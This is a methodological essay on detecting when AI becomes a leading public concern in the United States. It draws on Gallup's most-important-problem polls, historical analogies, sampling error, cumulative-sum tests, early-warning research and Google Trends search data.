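Concern about the environment took far longer to rise. In 1965 Gallup showed people a list of ten problems and asked which three the government should give most attention. Air and water pollution ranked ninth, chosen by 17%. By late April 1970 it ranked second, chosen by 53%. Resources adds that the interviews took place just after the first Earth Day, so the 53% probably reflects concern at its peak. Because people chose three problems from a fixed list, these figures aren't directly comparable with the 3% from the open-ended question, but they are still good evidence that the rise was large.

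Politicians gave little warning that the public would become concerned about the environment. *Earth Day Thirty Years Later*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, recalls that Richard Nixon and Hubert Humphrey, the main candidates for president in 1968, both campaigned without raising the subject. Within two years it was a major public concern.

What happened next with pollution gives reason to doubt that growing concern about AI will eventually make it a top concern. The pollster Louis Harris found that the share of Americans who called air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, yet pollution had all but vanished from the lists of biggest problems. The gap was still there two decades later. *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day* (Bowman, 1996) reports that 47% of Americans called pollution a very serious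 threat in May 1994, but the environment reached 1% in only one of ten open-ended CBS News/New York Times polls from January 1994 to January 1995.

A survey that Bowman cites gives some idea why. In December 1994, Peter Hart's polling firm asked voters who had not mentioned the environment why it had not influenced their vote. The most common answer, from 35%, was that other issues were more urgent, and 23% said the candidates had not discussed it. Only 8% thought enough had already been done.

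### AI in the spring of 2023

In spring 2023, a shift in mass concern about AI seemed to be starting. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March, news coverage surged, and by the end of May prominent researchers and executives had signed public warnings about AI. An analyst might reasonably have predicted that AI would become a leading public concern within a year.

Technology almost certainly did not become a top concern for Americans in 2023 or the first half of 2024. In seven monthly polls from December 2023 to June 2024, Gallup (2024) never found more than 1% of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem, and in June nobody in the sample did. These polls cannot rule out a short-lived rise in the summer of 2023. But a rise big enough to make technology a top concern would have had to appear and disappear by December, at a time when none of the issues people felt in their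 own lives was easing much. In every month of 2023, between 29% and 38% of Americans named an economic problem.

Some pollsters would have missed a rise in concern about AI. The Economist/YouGov (2023) asked Americans in June how important each of 15 issues was to them, and AI was not on the list.

The spring of 2023 therefore counts as a false alarm, because the shift did not follow the signal within the stated period. One false alarm is too few to calculate how often such signals fail, but it does show that heavy coverage and expert warnings are not enough to produce a shift, even together. The rises in concern after September 11, COVID-19 and inflation all involved harm that people could see or feel, while the 2023 warnings about AI were mostly about future harm.

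### Which kind of rise AI would resemble

Concern about **job losses** would most likely follow the same pattern as concern about inflation. Official employment data would worsen first, and people would begin to name the problem some months later if the delay were similar. They would keep naming it for as long as jobs stayed scarce. In September 2011, two years after the recession officially ended, 39% of Americans still named jobs or unemployment.

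People worried about layoffs might not name AI. Answers about the Iran war, for example, were split between the war itself and its effect on fuel. In April 2026, 8% of Americans named the war and 3% named fuel, but by June each was at 4%. If layoffs led 10% of Americans to name jobs, the technology figure would reach 3% only if about three in ten of those people mentioned AI and Gallup counted them under technology. Unemployment could rise sharply and fall again without a shift as defined here, even as the public grew very angry about AI.

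**An accident or attack** would make AI a top concern most quickly. If people blamed AI by name, a single month at 9% would be enough. But even a serious incident might not have that effect. A war involving American forces was a top concern for only 8% of Americans in its second month. COVID-19 and the September 11 attacks were top concerns for far more people, but they threatened or killed Americans at home on a scale that few AI incidents would match. Concern about AI would probably fade within a year or so unless further incidents followed.

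Concern about **electricity prices** would behave most like concern about fuel in 2026 or energy in 2001. It could rise within a few months and fall just as fast if bills came down. Of these routes, it is the least likely to lift the technology category, because people can complain about a higher bill without connecting it to technology. To make that connection, they have to be told that data centres are responsible, and believe it. In September 2026 Gallup put the cost of living at 13% and energy supplies below 0.5%, so any anger about power bills was probably already being counted under the cost of living.

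Job losses would give the analyst the most warning. An accident would probably give the least but produce the clearest shift, because it would be the most likely to make people say "AI" when Gallup calls. A mixed case is also possible, in which an event leads people to put a name to something they have felt for months. For example, if one large company replaced most of its staff with AI in a year when jobs were already hard to find, the technology figure could rise much faster than the employment data alone would suggest.

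## Separating real movement from noise in polls

Gallup's technology figure rose from below 0.5% to 1% in April 2026 and fell back in May. In a poll of about 1,000 people, a handful of answers can make that difference, so the change is not evidence of a shift. Anyone watching polls for early signs of one will see many such movements and needs rules for deciding which to ignore.

### Two points near zero and two points near half

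Pollsters interview a sample of people, and a different sample would have given slightly different results. The *standard error* measures how far a poll's figure typically is from the one they would get by interviewing everybody. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Chance alone puts a poll's figure off by more than two standard errors only about one time in twenty.

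Pollsters usually publish a single margin of error, which is about two standard errors for a share near 50%. The error is smaller for small shares. Bentley University's *New report shows public desire for businesses to speak out hits new*, on a 2024 survey, gives a margin of 2.1 points for shares around 50% and 1.3 points for shares around 10% or 90%.

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,200 people in each of two surveys. Both surveys have sampling error, so the standard error of the change between them is

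*√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)*

If the share naming AI as the top problem rises from 1% to 3% between two polls of 1,200 people each, the standard error of the change is √((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97)/1,200) = 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points, so the two-point rise is about 3.5 standard errors. If the share worried about AI rises from 50% to 52%, the standard error is √((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48)/1,200) = 0.0204, or 2.04 points, so the same rise is only about one standard error.

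Real polls are less precise than this because their samples are lopsided. Of the 1,200 people Gallup interviewed in July 2026, 205 were aged 18 to 34 and 704 were 55 or older. Gallup weighted the answers to match the population, so each younger person counted about 1.5 times and each older person about 0.7 times. The results therefore depend heavily on a relatively small group's answers. The *design effect* is the factor by which weighting increases the square of the standard error.

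A simple random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of error of 2.8 points. Gallup reports 4 points, which implies a design effect of (4/2.8)², or about 2. This estimate is rough because Gallup rounds its margins. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) also reports 4 points, with 1,001 interviews, and any single design effect from about 1.5 to 2.1 could produce both margins. With a design effect of 2, Gallup's 1,200 interviews are about as precise as 600 from a simple random sample, and the standard errors are multiplied by √2.

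| Change | Standard error, simple sample | Size of the change | Standard error, design effect of 2 | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 0.57 points | 3.5 standard errors | 0.81 points | 2.5 standard errors |
| 50% to 52% | 2.04 points | 1.0 standard errors | 2.89 points | 0.7 standard errors |

At such low shares the formula becomes unreliable. If nobody in the sample names AI, for example, it gives a standard error of zero, as though the pollster had proved that nobody in the country would. An exact method uses the number of people instead of the percentages. With an effective sample size of 600 in each survey, 1% is 6 people and 3% is 18. If nothing had changed, each of those 24 people would have been equally likely to turn up in either survey, and 24 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 6 to 18 only 2.3% of the time. The formula would have put that chance at 1.3%,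 so the rise still looks real, but less certain than the formula suggested.

Rounding can also make a change look larger than it is. A published rise from 1% to 3% could be a rise from 1.4% to 2.6%, which is only 1.5 standard errors. Analysts should use the unrounded figures if they can get them.

A change can therefore show up sooner in small salience figures than in large worry figures if both move by a similar number of points, but they may not. With a design effect of 2, worry would have to rise by about seven points to stand out as clearly as a rise in salience from 1% to 3%, and it has moved that far before. Pew's measure of concern rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, while technology almost certainly stayed far below 3% in Gallup's question. Worry figures are good at showing large changes in worry, but a forecaster waiting for salience to rise learns more from an increase in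 salience from 1% to 2% than from a two-point increase in worry. Pew's latest change, from 50% to 52%, is probably within sampling error even with a sample of about 3,500.

### Pollsters, wording and the telephone

A poll's published margin of error covers only sampling error. Two firms can ask similar questions in the same month and get very different results even if nobody's opinion has changed.

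Three surveys from mid-2026 show how much the wording matters. In May, 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on its annual survey with Bentley University. In June, 52% told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI. In June and July, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Combined into one series, these results would show worry rising 13 points in a month and then falling back. All three questions offered a middle answer, and the share choosing it ranged from 35% in the Annenberg survey to 52% in the Bentley-Gallup survey.

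Results from open-ended questions also vary because each firm sorts the answers in its own way. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asks people to name the most important political issue in a few words. In mid-June it put 12% of answers under "politics", while Gallup put 26% under government and poor leadership that month. Napolitan's results also vary from week to week. Immigration fell from 7% to 5% in late May and was at 8% a week later. The 5% came from a poll dated May 26 alone, the day after Memorial Day, while the other polls took several days, so different people may have been at home to answer.

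A *mode effect* is a difference in answers caused by the way people take a survey, such as hearing a question from an interviewer instead of reading it on a screen. Gallup has tested its monthly surveys by telephone and web in parallel since 2021. It found that switching to the web could change many of its long-running measures, so it has kept the monthly series on the telephone. If Gallup moves the most important problem question online, the technology figure could jump suddenly, and an analyst should not count the jump as evidence of a shift in concern unless Gallup has run both versions side by side.

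Changing the call centre that conducts a poll can affect its results. Gallup handed its telephone interviewing to an outside company in January 2024, after having both teams conduct the same survey in July, September and November 2023. Most results did not differ significantly between the teams, and the gaps that did appear narrowed as the teams aligned their methods, including how interviewers probe for answers. Probing is particularly important for open-ended questions, since a person who first says "the economy" might mention AI if the interviewer asks whether there is anything else.

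Other changes of mode are too small to worry about. Pew's panel was entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey*, 2026), and now includes some telephone interviews. But only 126 of the 3,488 people in the June 2026 survey answered by telephone (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). If their answers had differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the overall figure would have moved by less than one point before weighting.

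### Pooling polls

Combining several polls reduces sampling error. Annenberg's summer survey used two samples, one of 652 people with a margin of error of 4.97 points and one of 668 with a margin of 4.88. Together they had a margin of 3.48. Halving the margin takes about four times as many interviews, so the gains from adding more polls soon shrink.

When polls differ in quality, an analyst should weight each by its number of interviews divided by its design effect. SSRS's *Americans doubt Trump is paying enough attention* (2026) describes a CNN poll of 1,225 adults with a design effect of 1.3, which makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 940. Gallup's July poll was nearly as large but only about as precise as a simple random sample of 600.

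Before pooling polls from different firms, the analyst should subtract each firm's long-run average from its results. Suppose one firm usually finds that 4% of people choose AI as a top issue and another usually finds 1%. If only the first firm polls in June and only the second in July, a plain average falls from 4% to 1% even though opinion hasn't changed. The differences from each firm's own average are zero in both months.

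This requires each firm to have asked the same question for some time, and few have. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long, comparable series of opinion on AI are rare, and the two YouGov series it uses come out only twice a year. For salience, the best option is to pool Gallup's own polls.

The three-month average in the definition of the shift already filters out most noise. If the true share naming AI stayed at 1%, sampling error would practically never produce three readings that add up to nine points. If the true share stayed at 2%, it would do so in about 2% of three-month periods, assuming a design effect of 2 and Gallup's usual rounding. However, the average lags after a sudden rise because at first it still includes two months from before the rise.

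### Adding up small rises

A series can also climb so gradually that no single step stands out. Factory inspectors faced this problem with machines that drift slowly out of adjustment, and a *cumulative-sum test* is one solution. The analyst sets a normal level *b*, adds a small allowance *k* for noise, and keeps a running total of how far each new reading *x* exceeds the two together:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − b − k)*

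The total never goes below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. When the total reaches a limit chosen in advance, the test raises an alarm.

For Gallup's technology category, an analyst might take 0.5% as normal, allow another 0.5 points for noise, and set the limit at 3. The readings below are invented.

| Month | Reading | Reading minus 1 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
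| 2 | 2% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2% | +1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2% | +1 | 3 (alarm) |

No reading differs from the previous one by more than a point, which is about 1.4 standard errors with a design effect of 2. The alarm still goes off well before a shift, when the three-month average is only 1.7%.

How often the test gives a false alarm depends on whether the analyst has the normal level right. If the true share is 0.5%, the total will practically never reach 3. If the share has been 1% all along, the total will trigger a false alarm after about two years on average. A real jump to 2% would trigger an alarm in about three months. The total stays at zero throughout Gallup's readings from January to July 2026.

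The running-total test would have signaled a rise in worry about AI in 2025. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. The poll's margin of error is about 4 points, so one standard error is about 2. With a normal level of 34%, an allowance of 1 point and a limit of 8 points, the running total reaches 5 in March and passes the limit in April, at 11. But the 34% comes from one poll, which may have been unusually low. If the normal level was really 37%, the total doesn't pass the limit until June.

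Either way, the rise was almost certainly real, but technology was still below 0.5% in Gallup's question a year later. Not every measure of worry rose in YouGov's surveys. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while the share worried about their own job or hours stayed at about 35%. A cumulative sum can establish that a series has moved, but the analyst still has to know whether that series usually moves before salience does.

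### Whether volatility gives warning

Some scientists have looked for warnings in how a series fluctuates instead of whether it rises. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence from lakes, past climates, epileptic seizures and financial markets. Its main idea is *critical slowing down*, which means that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. For example, a scare about AI might normally fade within a month. If the public were close to a lasting change of mind, the same scare might take three months, and the next one would arrive before it had faded.

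The slower recovery should leave two traces in the data. Each reading resembles the previous one more closely (higher *autocorrelation*), and the readings spread more widely (higher *variance*). Scheffer and colleagues show why with a simple model in which *y* is the distance from the normal level, *α* is the fraction of it left by the next reading, and *σε* is a random shock:

*yₙ₊₁ = αyₙ + σεₙ, which gives a variance of σ²/(1 − α²)*

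If half of each disturbance remains at the next reading, the variance is 1.33σ². If nine-tenths remains, the variance is 5.26σ², so the swings are about twice as wide for shocks of the same size. At the tipping point, *α* reaches 1 and the variance becomes infinite.

Some evidence comes from outside simulations. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion* (Chung, Chew and Lai, 2016) studied American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 and reported one irreversible shift in party support, in 1991, preceded by slowing down.

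A single shift picked out of the past is weak evidence that a warning sign works. The ecologists Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed why in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated 1,000 animal populations in a constant environment, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Many of those 266 showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. A population that dies out by chance must first drift far from its normal level, and that drift looks like a warning. It had no predictive value, however, because a population that had drifted just as far would usually have recovered. An analyst who studied only issues that became top concerns, such as terrorism and inflation, would make the same mistake. To avoid it, she would also have to count the issues on which concern fluctuated without leading to a lasting shift.

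In a second paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the same two ecologists measured how often rising variance works as an early warning. They compared it with a more demanding method that fits one equation for a stable system and another for a system nearing a tipping point, then checks which describes the data better.

| Data | Readings | Collapses caught by rising variance, at 5% false alarms | Collapses caught by fitted equations, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from rising variance, when catching 90% of collapses |
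|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% |
| Ancient ice ages | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% |

Rising variance was useless in the two real datasets because it did no better than an indicator that went off at random, which would catch 5% of collapses at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The longer dataset had 121 readings, equivalent to ten years of monthly polls. Fitting equations did much better, but Boettiger and Hastings call their test a best case because it assumed that the system was approaching the right kind of tipping point. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down at all. Scheffer and colleagues accept that a sudden outside shock, which for AI could be a major accident, gives no such warning.

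Gallup reports any share below 0.5% as an asterisk, which leaves the technology series with almost no variance to measure. Sampling error also grows with the share. If the true share naming AI rose smoothly from 0.5% to 2%, the sampling variance would roughly quadruple, and the series would look more volatile just because the share was higher. The random error in each poll also hides any rise in autocorrelation, and polling more often doesn't solve this if each sample is tiny.

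Volatility in monthly polls should therefore get no weight in a forecast. The idea may be more useful for measuring recovery after known events. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions*, which applies the theory to social and technological change, suggests timing how long a system takes to return to normal after each identified disturbance. An analyst could do this after each major AI incident, but would need a daily measure with little sampling error.

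### Whether young adults move first

A national average can hide a change that has begun in one part of the population. Young adults are the obvious group to watch for early change in views on AI. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who say AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, while the share among all adults rose from 31% to 39%.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Gallup (2026) surveyed 3,270 adults. If 600 people in each year's survey were under 30 and the design effect was 2, the standard error of the young adults' rise would be about 4 points. Their 11-point rise is probably real, but it exceeds the rise among all adults by only 3 points, which is less than that standard error. Young adults' other answers also became more negative. For example, the share who had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from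 29% to 41%. These answers don't provide independent confirmation, because they come from the same people, and an unusually gloomy sample would answer all of the questions more negatively.

The change since 2023 is much harder to attribute to chance. That year, 30% of young adults and 40% of all adults said AI did more harm than good. By 2026, the figure for young adults had risen 17 points to 47%, while the figure for all adults had returned to almost its 2023 level.

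For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI, and had 8,551 answers by the end of May 2026. Eleven answers give a very noisy daily figure, but months of them together show when a trend changed. Jones found that support rose until about April 18, 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, and then fell by about one point a year on a seven-point scale. Support fell faster among younger people, by an extra 0.09 points a year for each decade younger.

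Jones calls the date of the turn speculative. His respondents signed up to take paid surveys on the website Prolific, and only about 5% were 65 or older, so the survey is a poor guide to how the oldest Americans compare with younger ones. Respondents' written explanations may be more useful, because the odds that someone mentioned water or electricity grew more than sixfold per year. This suggests that the reasons for opposing AI were changing along with the amount of opposition.

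But becoming negative faster is different from becoming negative first. Pew's figures cover more years, and they show young adults following their elders.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Change 2021–2023 | Change 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% | +11 | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | +14 | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% | +18 | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | +18 | −2 |

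Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023, most among people over 50. Young adults took three more years to catch up. Views on jobs followed a similar pattern. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, a smaller share than among people aged 30 to 64, but by 2026 the share had risen to 73%, level with the older group. Some of the change among young adults may come from turnover in the age group rather than from people changing their minds, since in three years about a quarter of people aged 18 to 29 turn 30 and new 18-year-olds take their place.

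The table also shows that the average can stay flat while concern changes within age groups. Concern among all adults was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but only because a large fall among people aged 50 to 64 offset the rise among the young.

Opposition to data centres is the one case where young adults may have shifted before older ones. Annenberg interviewed largely the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61% overall, from 58% to 70% among adults under 30, and from 41% to 57% among those 65 and over. By summer, the oldest group was about as opposed as the youngest had been in winter. This is consistent with young adults shifting first, but also with all age groups reacting to the same news from different starting points.

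On AI in general, the same survey found no clear movement. The share of all adults expecting a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%. Among the young it fell from 53% to 47%, the opposite of the trend in the other surveys. But each wave included only about 215 young people, so a six-point change is roughly one standard error. Interviewing the same people twice helps because the analyst can compare each person's answers, without the chance differences between two separate samples. This made Annenberg's margins of error for the change about a quarter narrower, but the overall fall of about two points was still within them.

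The more subgroups an analyst examines, the more false positives she will find. Annenberg repeated five questions and split the answers into ten groups by age, party and use of AI, which makes 50 possible changes. Even if nobody's opinion had moved, two or three of those changes would probably pass the usual significance test. The analyst should choose the group in advance and wait for a second survey to confirm any change.

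So far, young adults have possibly led other people once and clearly lagged them once in worry about AI or opposition to it. Neither case shows that they name AI as a top problem before other people do, so a rise in their worry should count for little more than a similar rise in anyone else's. Gallup's monthly poll is too small to track the share of young adults who name AI as a top problem, since 3% of its 205 respondents aged 18 to 34 is about six people. Combining six months of polls would give about 1,200 respondents in that age group, enough to detect a rise from 1% to 3% between one half-year and the next.

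## What search data can show

Polls about AI come out once a month at best. Google Trends, which is free, publishes search data within minutes and goes back to 2004. If people look up a danger before they mention it to pollsters, search data could alert an analyst to a shift between Gallup polls. But searches measure attention, and people look things up for many reasons besides worry. Google warns that its data are not a poll, and that a spike shows only that many people are searching for a topic "for some unspecified reason".

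### How Google Trends produces its numbers

Google takes a sample of searches, counts those for the chosen term, and divides by all searches in the same place and period. It then sets the highest share in the period to 100 and scales the others to match:

*index = 100 × (share of searches in this month) / (highest share in any month)*

The counts below are invented.

| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Per million | Index, downloaded after month 3 | Index, downloaded after month 4 |
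|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 100 million | 24 | 60 | 15 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 100 million | 40 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 125 million | 35.2 | 88 | 22 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 125 million | 160 | – | 100 |

In month 3 people searched for the term 400 more times than in month 2, but the index fell because searches for everything else grew faster. The peak in month 4 then rescaled all the earlier values to a quarter of what they had been. An analyst who set her alarm threshold at 50 would get three alarms from the first download but none for the same months from the second. She should keep every download and set her thresholds as multiples of an earlier level, because rescaling doesn't change those ratios.

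The first of these problems has misled researchers in several studies, who used the index unadjusted and concluded that public interest in biodiversity was declining. The ecologists Zuzana Burivalova and David Wilcove, with their co-author Rhett Butler, accounted for how the index works and found that interest in conservation was rising, according to Mongabay's *Google searches reveal public interest in conservation is rising* (2018).

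Google Trends data is least reliable for rare search terms. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025), in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, explain that Google draws different samples of searches on different days, so two downloads for the same term and period can even trend in opposite directions. Google gives no margin of error, and it shows a 0 when few people searched. People rarely type out their worries about AI, so searches for them are often rare. A marketing agency's figures in The Independent put "will AI take my job" at hundreds of searches a month across Britain. The analyst should download such a series on several days and average the results. Only 26 of the 360 studies that Hölzl and her colleagues reviewed had done this.

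Percentage increases can also be very large and imprecise when the starting number is small. The marketing blog mr-branding (2023) reported that American searches about AI taking jobs were about 7,800% higher in December 2023 than ten years earlier. A rise from 1 to 79 on Google's scale would give that figure, but a rounded 1 can represent any value from 0.5 to 1.5, so the true increase could be between about 5,200% and 15,700%.

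### Which issues' searches match the polls

*Capturing Curiosity* (Ripberger, 2011) was one of the first tests of search data as a measure of public attention. It compared searches about health care, global warming and terrorism with the number of New York Times stories on each, and found that the two moved together. This supports using searches to measure attention, but if searches only follow the news, they add little to a count of articles.

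In *Internet search data and issue salience* (2014), Jonathan Mellon used a test closer to a forecaster's needs, comparing weekly searches with answers to Gallup's most important problem question. He first checked the series for trends and seasonal patterns that could produce a false match, then used regressions to measure how much of the movement in Gallup's figures the searches accounted for. Searches worked for fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism but did less well on other issues, and many sensible-looking terms failed. A count of searches for "jobs", for example, includes people looking up Steve Jobs (*Google trends*, lecture notes).

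Concern about at least two of Mellon's four issues, fuel and the economy, swung by 20 points or more in Gallup's polls during the years he studied, 2004 to 2010. Gallup's technology figure has barely moved, so analysts have almost no changes in concern to compare with AI searches. They can't use Mellon's method to validate the searches against Gallup until the figure rises, and that rise is what they want to predict.

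The environment is a closer comparison because few Americans name it either. In *Googling environmental issues*, Qin and Peng (2016) began with four terms based on Gallup's own categories and used a Google tool to find 693 others with similar search patterns. They kept the 39 they both judged relevant and compared the average with 66 monthly Gallup readings from January 2008 to June 2013. Each series helped forecast the other, so neither clearly led. Even a year ahead, searches accounted for only 16% of the error in forecasting Gallup's figure.

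Qin and Peng also fitted their model to the first 54 months and used it to forecast the last 12. The forecast for Gallup's figure rose, as the real figure did. The two drifted apart, but the real values stayed inside the model's 95% range. The forecast for searches was almost perfect, mainly because past searches predict future ones well. Qin and Peng conclude that the two measures "can forecast each other well", but this overstates how well searches forecast Gallup's figure.

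Another doubt is that their list of terms includes "biomes", "desert plants" and "vegetation", which people seem more likely to look up for homework than out of alarm. The school calendar might be one reason the 39 terms rose and fell together so closely, with an average correlation of 0.90.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. Of the studies Hölzl and colleagues reviewed that used searches to measure salience, only 22% checked whether their search terms measured it. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American searches for 20 AI terms into a monthly index and reports a correlation of 0.57 with the share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. But the correlation is based on three points in time, and three pairs of random numbers would produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time. People can also hear a lot about AI without worrying about it.

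Searches have a clearer advantage where people are afraid to answer pollsters honestly. *Google search data for psychological scientists* (Moon and Barlev, 2026) cites research that found signs of widespread dissent in Russian searches after the invasion of Ukraine, when polls showed near-uniform support for the war. Americans have little reason to hide their opinion of AI, so this advantage hardly applies.

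### Google Flu Trends

A search measure can also work for a time and then fail. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate, before the official count came out, how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. By early 2013 its estimates were more than double the official figure (*The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014).

Google's engineers had tested 50 million search terms to find the ones that best fitted 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some fitted by chance. The engineers had to throw out searches about high school basketball, which is played in the flu season. The resulting model partly detected winter rather than flu, and it missed the swine flu epidemic of 2009, which came out of season.

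Google revised the model that year, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Lazer and his colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search page caused the errors. Google reported in 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase searches about flu even if no more people were ill.

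Older official data, adjusted for the season, were more accurate than Flu Trends, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points against 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so searches contained useful information. An analyst of AI concern should likewise check whether her search measure improves on assuming that Gallup's next technology figure will equal the last one.

Search behaviour is changing again, this time because of AI. Tech Newsday's *AI is reshaping how people look for information* describes people moving from short keywords to whole sentences, so a fixed list of search terms may miss their queries. Someone worried about her job may also ask a chatbot instead of Google. Google Trends also leaves out the searches that Google's AI features run to compose an answer.

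### The ratio of worried searches

Most people who search for AI probably want to use it, so total AI searches are a poor measure of concern. Even searches that mention jobs can come from people who hope to work in AI. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job seeker searches for AI roles have grown* (2026) reports that job seekers' searches for AI work have grown persistently since spring 2025.

A better measure is the *worried-query ratio*, which divides searches that express a worry, such as "AI taking jobs" or "AI danger", by all searches about AI. These figures are invented:

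| | Ordinary month | Popular new chatbot | Wave of layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI searches | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Worried searches | 10,000 | 15,000 | 24,000 |
| Ratio | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Total AI searches rise most in the chatbot month, while worried searches as a share of AI searches rise most with the layoffs. But that share halves in the chatbot month even though the number of worried searches rises by half. The analyst should therefore also track worried searches as a share of all Google searches, and take a rise seriously only when both shares go up.

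Google Trends can put several terms on one scale, but searches expressing worry about AI are so rare that they may round to zero beside the total for AI. A third term of medium volume can link the two, much as Qin and Peng compared their 39 terms by pairing each with the same unrelated term, "IT Job", whose volume was steady. Suppose the worried terms score 20 when the medium term scores 80, and the medium term scores 4 when all AI searches score 100. The worried terms then equal 20/80 × 4/100, or 1%, of all AI searches.

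The choice of terms can decide the result. Qin and Peng describe an earlier study, by McCallum and Bury, in which searches for "climate change" rose while those for "pollution" fell, so concern could appear to rise or fall depending on the term chosen. *AI anxiety surges among Americans in 2025* reports that the cybersecurity publication Cybernews and a partner company sorted American searches expressing worry about AI from January to October 2025 into five groups, and found more anxiety about control and regulation than about jobs. In the British figures in The Independent, jobs ranked first. The two countries may differ, but the choice of terms may also explain the gap. *AI Anxiety Surges In U.S. Workforce, Privacy Concerns Dominate* (Allwork.Space, 2025) lists "is AI legal" among the leading American terms, and a shop owner might search for that because she wants to use AI for her advertisements.

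The analyst should settle the list of search terms before looking at any graph, so that she doesn't pick terms that produce the result she expects. She can start with the words people use in open-ended survey answers and add the related searches that Google displays. Two people then separately mark each term as worried, practical or unclear, and she keeps only the terms that both mark as worried, which would probably exclude "Is AI legal". She then dates the list and doesn't change it.

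The list for all AI searches needs similar care, since Gemini is also a star sign and Claude a first name. New products will also appear, so the analyst might revise the list once a year and run the old and new versions side by side for a few months. A written list of terms is safer for a series that has to stay consistent for years than Google's ready-made "topics", which cover misspellings and other languages and which Google recommends over single terms. Google doesn't publish what each topic includes, and when Hölzl and her colleagues tried one, its values were sometimes lower than those for a single word it should have contained.

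### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia is a useful check because the foundation that runs it publishes daily views of every article as plain counts. A later peak doesn't change the earlier numbers, and the counts don't come from a hidden sample. The analyst can build the same kind of ratio by dividing views of articles such as "Technological unemployment" by views of "ChatGPT" and other product pages, again choosing the articles beforehand.

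If worried searches double on Google while views of the matching Wikipedia articles stay flat, the increase may reflect a quirk of Google's sample or a change in its search page. When the two measures agree, they are not fully independent evidence, because many readers reach Wikipedia through Google. Views of English-language articles also combine Americans with readers in Britain, India and elsewhere. And if chatbots answer questions that people used to look up on Wikipedia, views could fall while interest grows.

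### AI searches and the polls since 2023

Searches about AI have surged more than once without a shift in mass concern afterward. In December 2023, months after that spring's false alarm, mr-branding described searches about AI taking jobs as at an all-time high. Mass concern didn't shift in the next six months either.

In early November 2025, Urdiales Antelo (2025) reported that American searches for "AI-proof jobs" had surged over the previous month. This time the polls had moved first, as YouGov's measure of worry about AI had already climbed in the first half of 2025. By September 2026, the surge had not led to a rise in the salience of AI.

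The search surge may have come before a rise in worry about jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The surge fell between the two yearly polls, so they can't show whether workers' fear grew before it, after it or at the same time.

The more lasting changes in searches are harder to interpret as worry. National University's *AI, Skill Gaps, and the Fear of Being Left Behind* found that searches about the job market and searches about skills were only weakly related until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and that the two have since tended to rise and fall together. The university calls this anxiety, but people who see an opportunity in AI would also look up both.

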